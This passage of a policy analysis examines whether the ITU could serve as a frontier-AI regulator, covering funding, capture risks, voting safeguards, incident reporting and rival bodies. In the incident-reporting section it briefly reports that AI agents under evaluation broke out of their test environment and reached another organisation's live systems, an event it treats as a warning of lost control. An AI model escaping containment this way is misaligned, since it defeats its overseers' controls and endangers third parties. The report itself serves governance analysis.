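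A voluntary benchmark can gain influence without being contested. Wouters notes that African states in particular tend to follow ITU standards. If a health ministry in one of these states used such a benchmark to buy a chatbot, it would rely on questions and scoring methods that came largely from employees of companies that sell AI. Its officials might not notice a gap, such as missing questions about weapons, until after they had bought the product.

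### Who pays

ITU member states choose how much they pay by picking a number of contributory units from a scale. Each unit costs 318,000 Swiss francs a year. Before the Doha conference, the Secretary-General asked governments to announce their choices for 2028–2031. Only 42 replied, and the ITU assumes that the rest want to keep paying the same, according to its *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026).

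The United States and Japan have traditionally been the largest contributors, paying 30 units each, or about 9.5 million francs a year. The poorest countries can pay a sixteenth of a unit, about 20,000 francs. The largest contributors therefore pay 480 times as much as the smallest, but each country has one vote.

The United States pays about 6 percent of the ITU's budget, if a cut of 6 million francs amounts to 2 percent of two years' spending, as an ITU official told the committee. It pays 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, so it has less financial influence over the ITU than over the UN. The ITU Constitution also limits large contributors to reducing their payments by about 15 percent at a time. The United States could go from 30 contribution units to 25, which would cost the ITU about 1.6 million francs a year.

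A government could stop paying its contributions and would lose its vote only after falling about two years behind. By then, the United States would owe 19 million francs, more than three times the 6 million that the ITU was already struggling to save in 2026 and 2027. This would put real pressure on the staff, but the United States would also lose its vote.

Reduced contributions from poorer states are a different problem, because they limit what the ITU can afford but don't give a rich state control over it. Ecuador, which pays a quarter of a unit and had no arrears, asked to pay less from 2028 because of an internal armed conflict. The committee supported a temporary reduction, which would cost the ITU at most 60,000 francs a year. Some councillors worried more about exceptions that the Council had granted between 1967 and 2006 and never properly reviewed.

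The ITU does not plan to raise its contributory unit before 2032, so a model regulator that started earlier would need other funding. If it charged developers for each application, the largest developers would become its main customers. If it relied on voluntary contributions from governments and companies, the donors could choose which projects to support. Even if the testers behaved perfectly, the United States would find it hard to accept a Chinese grant for testing American models, as would China if the roles were reversed.

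Governments can also spend money on influence by hosting conferences. LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) reports that Beijing has sponsored and hosted conferences of standards organisations and got Chinese nationals into senior positions. Other governments do this too, and a host gains goodwill and publicity but no extra votes.

### What a company gets for its fee

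A company that joins the ITU as a Sector Member usually pays at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year, which is half a contribution unit. A state's unit is worth five times as much. ITU's *Notification Issue No. 1700* (2026) lists four new Sector Members, three of them Chinese: the satellite operator Guodian Gaoke, the phone maker Xiaomi and the cloud company UCloud, which pays only a sixteenth of a unit. Twelve other companies, including three Chinese and two American ones, joined as associates, which take part in a single study group. One issue is a small sample, and in 2021 the United States still had more ITU members in total than any other country, with China second, according to SESEC.

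A frontier developer can easily afford the membership fee, which gives it a place in the drafting groups. Wouters cites delegates who said that companies, rather than governments, increasingly write the ITU's standards. Companies often have the only engineers who understand the subject. This would be especially true of frontier AI, because developers know far more about their models than most governments do.

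At treaty conferences, governments can put company employees on their delegations. Satellite operators have also found governments willing to file claims for them, as SpaceX did through Tonga. In May 2026 one councillor complained that developing countries often use their free filings to help developed countries. An AI developer that found a government to file for it would also have that government to defend its application.

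So far developers have shown little interest in working through the UN. Tony Oweke, a research fellow who, as an adviser to Kenya's mission, helped create the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies call on governments to cooperate but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI. Companies would have a stronger reason to take part if the ITU could delay their products.

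### The AI for Good Global Commission

The companies did accept seats on the AI for Good Global Commission, which Bogdan-Martin launched in July 2026 with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. Its members include heads of state, executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, and figures from Anthropic, Google and the Canadian developer Cohere (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

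The commission includes no civil society or academic voices, according to an open letter to Bogdan-Martin, which argued that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives." Sonia Livingstone, an expert on child safety at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, said organisations working with vulnerable people hear soonest from people affected by AI. Giulio Coppi of the digital-rights group Access Now said the accompanying summit had spent the week listening to industry's idea of what "good" means. Access Now planned a rival event called "Not AI for Good".

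The ITU has a reasonable defence. The commission cannot make rules, and it could hardly widen access to AI without the companies that own the models and chips. Civil society groups did take part in the summit. The ITU and UNESCO set up a similar commission on broadband in 2010, and it has worked as an advocacy group ever since.

That defence would fail if the commission started to advise on which models may be released. Nvidia sells chips to many of the developers that a regulator would judge, while Anthropic and Google would be judging their own products and those of competitors. Having campaigners and academics on the commission would not remove these conflicts of interest, but they could object to them in meetings. The commission also shows that a Secretary-General can give some companies a regular place beside heads of state by choosing whom to invite, without a vote of the members.

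### Would the ITU serve Beijing or Washington?

American critics mostly fear Chinese influence. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Countering China’s Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* that China has for years sought influential posts for its citizens and subsidised its companies' participation in standards work. OXIL, a British research company, reports that anonymous standards insiders described Chinese representatives as astute at using procedure for strategic advantage.

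Others think the alarm about Chinese influence goes too far. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) found that Chinese representation in standards bodies generally was "far from reaching a disproportionate level". This is consistent with what Baron and Kanevskaia found at other organisations, but hard to reconcile with the 25 Chinese chairs and vice-chairs, compared with five American ones, in the ITU's standardization sector. ITIF (2021) examined patents, proposals and leadership in wireless standards and judged that the figures did not justify panic, but that the US government still had reason to worry about unfair tactics.

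The evidence best supports a limited version of the fear that Beijing could capture the ITU. Chinese institutions strongly influence the ITU's voluntary AI standards, including the only benchmark a regulator could readily borrow, but they do not control its elections, its treaties or the decisions of the Radio Regulations Board.

The opposite fear is that the ITU would protect American developers. Its Secretary-General is American, its other top officials come from countries friendly to the United States, and American companies are well represented on the AI commission. But under this Secretary-General, the Radio Regulations Board found against Norway over SpaceX's Starlink terminals in Iran. The American government also had to make a proposal to try to stop the ITU's work on AI governance, whereas a captured agency would have dropped that work when asked.

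Washington can keep the ITU weak by refusing to ratify a treaty, objecting to a standard on the slow approval route, and withholding its classified tests. American developers benefit from a weak regulator whether or not they take part in its meetings. China can use most of the same methods to protect its open-weight developers.

Either side could also capture a regulator through a rule that looks neutral. Suppose the ITU required every frontier developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within 24 hours. A company that hosts its own model could comply, but one that publishes its weights could not. Most American frontier models would pass, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, would fail. If the rule instead required developers to offer a model to users in all member states on equal terms, open-weight models would pass easily, but an American model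 released in stages to trusted partners would fail. There are respectable arguments for both rules, so an observer could not tell from the text whether capture had occurred.

### Safeguards from other organisations

Several organisations give some members more votes than others. Baron and Kanevskaia note that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, typically allocates votes by a member's size and financial contribution. The ITU would have to amend its Constitution to weight its member states' votes. Each state would have an equal vote on that amendment, and most would lose influence if it passed. Weighting votes by computing power would also give most of the influence to the countries that the regulator was supposed to restrain.

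A double majority would be fairer. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, some votes need a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most developed ones. A new treaty on models could require a majority of the states that host frontier developers and a majority of the rest. If five states counted as hosts, three would form a majority of that group, so neither the United States nor China could block a decision alone. China would probably object, because the most likely other hosts, such as Canada, France, the United Kingdom and South Korea, are American allies.

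Independent inspectors would make it harder for a government or company to control what the regulator knows, but the ITU's members are wary of outside inspection even of the union itself. In 1982, when the ITU accepted the statute of the Joint Inspection Unit, which examines how UN agencies are run, members attached reservations that deny the unit any power to investigate telecommunication matters. In May 2026 one councillor suggested that the Plenipotentiary Conference consider withdrawing the reservations, and the chair of the relevant working group recommended further discussion. The conference could withdraw them by resolution, but giving inspectors a right to enter a developer's offices would require a treaty.

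Conflict-of-interest rules are the easiest to adapt, because the ITU already has some. Article 27 of the Constitution bars elected officials and staff from having a financial interest in any telecommunications enterprise. The ban would probably cover shares in Google, which runs its own undersea cables, but a lawyer could argue that Anthropic is not a telecommunications company. Staff rules could extend the ban to AI companies.

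Study groups have a bigger problem, because they depend on volunteers whose employers have a stake in the result. Baron and Kanevskaia mention a 1982 case in which the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers with ties to one maker of boiler safety devices used a committee's authority to suggest that a rival's product was unsafe. The IETF asks its participants to act as individuals rather than represent their employers, though nobody can fully enforce that.

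ITU members could require chairs and rapporteurs to declare their interests and step aside when a group judges a proposal from their own employer, as Radio Regulations Board members already do in cases about their own countries. They could add this rule to the study groups' working methods at the next standardization assembly without amending a treaty. Enough replacements with no stake in the outcome could be hard to find, because most people qualified to judge a test for frontier AI work for a developer, a government or an institute funded by either.

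## Smaller jobs for the ITU, and other bodies that could do the rest

There would be little to gain from capturing an office that only collected and passed on information, and the ITU could set one up without amending its Constitution. The ITU's present powers seem to allow four jobs: writing shared test methods, publishing voluntary notices of releases, passing on reports of incidents, and helping countries run open models. If the Doha text of Resolution 214 kept a ban on governance work, that ban could rule some of these out.

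### Four jobs that need no new treaty

Shared test methods are closest to the union's ordinary work. On 9 November, the day the Doha conference opened, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and creating a public repository for them. Somebody has to write that format, and the signatories expect help from the international network of testing institutes, which does not include China. ITU members could write a format with Chinese engineers taking part, in about nine months unless someone moved it to the slow procedure.

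The ITU could also collect test questions in languages that developers rarely check. The UN's scientific panel found that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). For example, a ministry in Ghana might find that a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Twi. But no developer would have to run the tests, and a bad result would matter only if a government or a large customer acted on it.

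A voluntary system for notifying the ITU of releases would cost little. The developer would send the model's name and version, how it was distributed, the tests it had passed and an emergency contact. For open weights, it would add the file's hash, so that a hospital could check that nobody had altered its copy. For hosted models, the most useful entry would be the date the service was due to end. At the recent pace of one leading model every two months, the ITU would handle about six important notices a year, plus many minor updates.

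*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review, describes an earlier proposal of this kind. Mulgan and others suggested a Global AI Observatory that would keep a registry of crucial AI systems and a standardised database of incidents. As with a compulsory register, a developer would gain nothing by filing unless buyers began to ask for it. Nobody could use the system to object to a release, and a company with something to hide would not take part.

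Incident reporting has the widest support. The leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in September asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and the Paris signatories called for quick results on the same subject. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested to Stokel-Walker that international action might be achievable on detecting incidents and sharing information about them.

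In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and reached another organisation's live systems (McKee, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). Suppose those systems had been in a country with no AI institute. Under a procedure copied from the one for radio interference, that country's government would fill in a standard form, and the ITU would forward it to the American government and ask for an answer. The ITU could then warn other members what to look for in their own logs. It would have to hold back some details until engineers had repaired the flaws, since sharing them earlier would also help attackers.

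The ITU's lack of power could be an advantage in collecting incident reports. American pilots report their own near misses to NASA, which removes their names, because they were reluctant to confess to the regulator that could take away their licences. Developers might similarly tell the ITU things they would not tell an authority that could ban their models. But reporting alone would give victims no remedy. At the AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, told an interviewer that a developer should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. A reporting system could at most give the bank evidence for a lawsuit.

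The fourth job, helping countries run open models, has already begun. The ITU has coordinated contributors from around the world in developing GENIE.AI (Global Empowerment, Intelligence and Equity), a generative AI system for public services. The ITU describes it as a reference implementation, meaning a working example that others can copy and adapt, and the developers use it to try out draft standards. Governments can experiment with it through GovStack, a project that offers reusable software for digital government. The ITU and the engineering association IEEE also run a competition to build AI tools for health, farming and climate needs in the Gambia, Lesotho and Bangladesh.

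A ministry with its own copy of a model keeps its service even if a foreign government orders the developer to suspend access, as happened in June. According to Xinhua, the UN panel said countries could adapt open models at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. It found that this data has the highest value for reuse but attracts the least investment, so the ITU might do more good by helping governments collect health or farming records in local languages than by building another chatbot.

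GENIE.AI will not give ministries a frontier model, though. The ITU says the project conforms to the Open Source AI Definition, which requires developers to release their weights and code and describe their training data in detail. Most leading open-weight models do not meet that standard, so a project that keeps to it will probably have to rely on weaker ones. Capable open models also need expensive machines. The eight-chip server that could hold Kimi K3 costs several hundred thousand dollars, excluding electricity and engineers.

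Helping countries to run open models would also conflict with deciding who may have them. The International Atomic Energy Agency both promotes and polices civil nuclear technology, and its critics have long complained about the conflict. If the ITU had trained thirty ministries to depend on open weights, it would find it hard to vote for a rule against publishing them. The union's secretariat has already asked members for more money to continue its current AI work, so it may have to choose among these jobs anyway.

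### Who else might do the rest

None of the four jobs would let the ITU stop a release or give a country access to a model. Several other bodies have at least discussed doing so.

The Group of Seven (G7) came closest to addressing who may receive a model. At their summit in France in mid-June, days after a US government directive cut off foreigners from Anthropic's models, its members discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, according to Stan's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). The G7 has no treaty, staff or court with which to turn that discussion into a rule. In practice, the US Commerce Department would decide who was trusted, and developers would add or remove users. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that the directive might be only the beginning of such controls. The German Marshall Fund's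 *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposed a transatlantic forum for settling disputes like the one over the directive, since they would otherwise recur with each stronger model.

On the day the G7 summit ended, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new independent intergovernmental body that will be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement there on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania also signed at a ceremony on 31 July,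 Fudan University (2026) reported. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports eight later signatories, which brings the total to 37, about a fifth of the ITU's membership.

The agreement's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Published accounts of it mention no power to license models, test them or inspect anyone, and SESEC reported that members were still settling the organisation's leadership and governance. WAICO has one advantage over the arrangements that Western governments have proposed, because it includes China, whose companies publish the strongest open weights. But China is offering developing countries cheap or free models, so it has more reason to use WAICO to spread Chinese models than to restrict them.

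The Finnish and Norwegian leaders' Call is more ambitious about safety. Besides mandatory testing by companies, it asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. The Call does not mention licensing models or deciding who may have them. It invites states to build on existing international mechanisms, which could include the ITU. It is also meant to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

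Verification is the hardest part of this proposal. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog. Such a watchdog would still need permission to enter developers' offices, and the two governments that could grant that permission for most frontier models did not sign the Call.

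Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the Bridgetown summit had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The summit took up parts of the Call. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on an AI Risk Management Framework, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

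That is weaker than the Call in one respect, because Guterres asked for credible, independent oversight but, in Xinhua's account, did not say which body should provide it, while the leaders in September had suggested a new institution. His deadline falls in November 2027, almost a year after he leaves office, so his successor would have to persuade the members. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Governments would probably find even these steps hard to agree on, since they split 79 to 57 over a much milder AI text that same month.

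The ITU already helps run the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the UN's scientific panel on AI. The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Guterres said that 111 of those countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The panel has since published two thematic briefs, and called the escape of OpenAI's agents an early warning of one way people could lose control of AI. Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that governments already have a roadmap for dealing with the risks, but neither the Dialogue nor the panel can require anyone to follow one. Tony Oweke told Stokel-Walker that the UN's next chance to review their powers would not come until 2027 or 2028.

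The table sets each arrangement beside the six jobs of a regulator. "None announced" means that public accounts mention nothing of the kind.

| Job | G7 "trusted partner" access | WAICO | Institution suggested in the Call | UN Dialogue and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a mandate | American export law | Founding agreement, with 37 signatories | None yet | General Assembly resolution |
| Agree binding rules | US licence conditions | None announced | Would need a treaty | No power to bind |
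| Write tests | Classified American tests | None announced | Would set standards | Panel reviews evidence but runs no tests |
| Keep a register | Developers' customer lists | None announced | Possible if states agree | None |
| Detect and answer breaches | Developer cuts off the user | None announced | Verification, then a meeting of states | None |
| Resist capture | Washington decides alone | China hosts it and has by far its strongest developers | Neither the US nor China has signed | Wide membership, but few powers worth capturing |

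Only the American arrangement could do all of the first five jobs today, but it does worst on the last. It also works only for hosted models and licensed transfers, so it would not stop an untrusted country from getting a Chinese open-weight model.

The institution in the Call would in principle be the best regulator of the four, because verification and a meeting of states would give others a say, but so far it is only a sentence in a declaration. Its supporters might get further by starting with the Paris Call, which has the backing of named companies, including Hugging Face, whose website many developers use to publish open weights. If Hugging Face agreed to check new files against a list of tested models, the signatories would gain some influence over a form of distribution that American controls have missed, although developers could still publish elsewhere. President Emmanuel Macron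 of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by the Bridgetown summit, and argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in signatories' markets. If the EU adopted that condition, developers would find it much harder to ignore than an ITU finding.

A country can join more than one arrangement. Kazakhstan's president signed the Call in September, two months after his country became a founding member of WAICO. Governments without a frontier developer can reasonably join several, since they do not know which one will get them a model.

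### Designs for sharing access

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper, described a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced models and spread access to them. Its examples included Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's bank of nuclear fuel. The paper also suggested that a share in AI's benefits might persuade states to accept safety rules. The two main problems it identified were that the same model can help a doctor and an attacker, and that many countries lack the infrastructure and training to use such models.

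That year's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven types, one of which was bodies that distribute benefits or access. It warned that states increasingly prefer to extend existing rules or adapt existing organisations. It listed the ITU among the organisations some writers wanted to adapt.

Governments have since tried some parts of the 2023 designs. The scientific panel resembles the paper's Commission on Frontier AI, which was meant to build agreement among experts. The international network of testing institutes does some of the work the paper assigned to a standards body, but it has no power to monitor compliance. The AI Safety Project, a CERN-style joint research laboratory, has no close equivalent, because most safety research still takes place in companies, universities and national institutes. The Collaborative has not been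 created either. The paper's table of functions listed no existing international effort to distribute advanced AI. Three years later, only the G7 discussion has dealt directly with access to the best models, and Washington would choose which partners received it.

Work on sharing AI's benefits between countries has instead moved towards helping them build and run AI. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and participants in Bridgetown suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropists pay for regional pools of AI chips that countries could share. With such a pool, ten countries could split the cost of the server in the Kimi K3 example, and each could run its own version of an open model. The pool would not help them if the most capable models stopped being open.

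Another proposal is for middle-sized economies to build their own frontier models. Researchers who wrote a memo on what they call AI bridge powers make the case for this (Uppsala University, 2026). They argue that such countries now face two bad choices. They can adopt foreign models and risk losing access to them, or limit their use of AI and risk falling behind for good. The researchers say that by pooling computing power, energy, talent and data, the countries could develop competitive models together. The June cut-off strengthens that argument, but a partnership of rich middle powers would do little for Lesotho unless it shared the results. It would also create another frontier developer to regulate, and its members would have to decide whether to publish the weights.

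A Collaborative today would face the same choice between security and independence. If it bought hosted access for the health ministries of 100 countries, the developer would keep the weights and could block a user who tried to make a weapon, but a US order like June's could cut off all 100 ministries in an afternoon. If the Collaborative held the weights itself, the service would continue despite such an order, but someone would have to guard the weights, which fit on a portable drive.

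The nuclear fuel bank offers a partial answer. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and a country that meets its safeguards conditions can buy some if the country's normal supply fails for reasons beyond its control. A model bank could likewise hold weights on secure machines in a neutral country and give eligible countries access when a supplier cut them off. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, the models would need replacing every few months, and the United States would have to license each new one. A government that wanted to keep the option of cutting off foreigners would have little reason to agree. It might agree if eligible countries took on a duty in return, such as stopping local companies from hosting stolen models.

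Relying on goodwill is risky, as the distribution of Covid-19 vaccines showed. COVAX, which Gavi helped run, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but only reached one billion in January 2022. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers first, so COVAX had to wait behind them. A Collaborative that bought access to models on the open market could also end up waiting behind rich countries whenever computing power was short.

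### A body for everyone or a group of suppliers

Guterres argues that the UN should lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. The case for a universal body like the ITU is strongest for people who live with AI but have no say in how companies build it. "The brakes sit with a handful of AI companies", Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker, adding that the few governments that host those companies share that control. A small state is also more likely to enforce a rule it helped write. Since weights can sit on a server anywhere, an agreement without most countries would leave plenty of places to host a forbidden model.

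However, a seat in an international body does not give a state any influence over a developer abroad. Tuvalu's vote in the ITU could not have stopped the June controls. Wide membership also slows decisions and weakens texts. Guterres himself said that institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are not adequately equipped for the shift of power to companies.

A small group of the states that hold the models could move faster. The American and Chinese governments have authority over nearly all the leading developers, and a joint rule on releases would not need a conference or a two-thirds majority. McKee's study of fifty older mechanisms of control supports starting small, because almost every one began when a single party adopted one rule without waiting for the rest. But if those fifty are mostly mechanisms that lasted, the study cannot show how many solo attempts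 failed.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest precedent. In 1975, after India had tested a nuclear device, seven supplier countries met in London to agree on conditions for selling nuclear technology. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, which were rivals but both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. The group has grown to 48 members without a treaty. Members apply its guidelines through their own export laws, and the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes them. Developing countries have long complained that the group works like a cartel. In 2008, members gave India an exemption at the urging of the United States, which hurt the group's reputation for even-handedness.

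An equivalent group for AI would need Washington and Beijing to share a goal, and at present they disagree about open weights. It would also have a conflict of interest, because its members' companies sell the models. Outsiders could spot a self-serving rule more easily if the group had to send its rules and reasons to a universal body, as the nuclear suppliers do. The ITU could receive these submissions without new powers.

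Some of what small states want does not depend on either kind of body. In Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of the sale. Barbados could write such a switch into its contracts for public services, and Article 34 already lets it block the traffic. But neither a contract nor the ITU can assure Barbados that a model will remain available.
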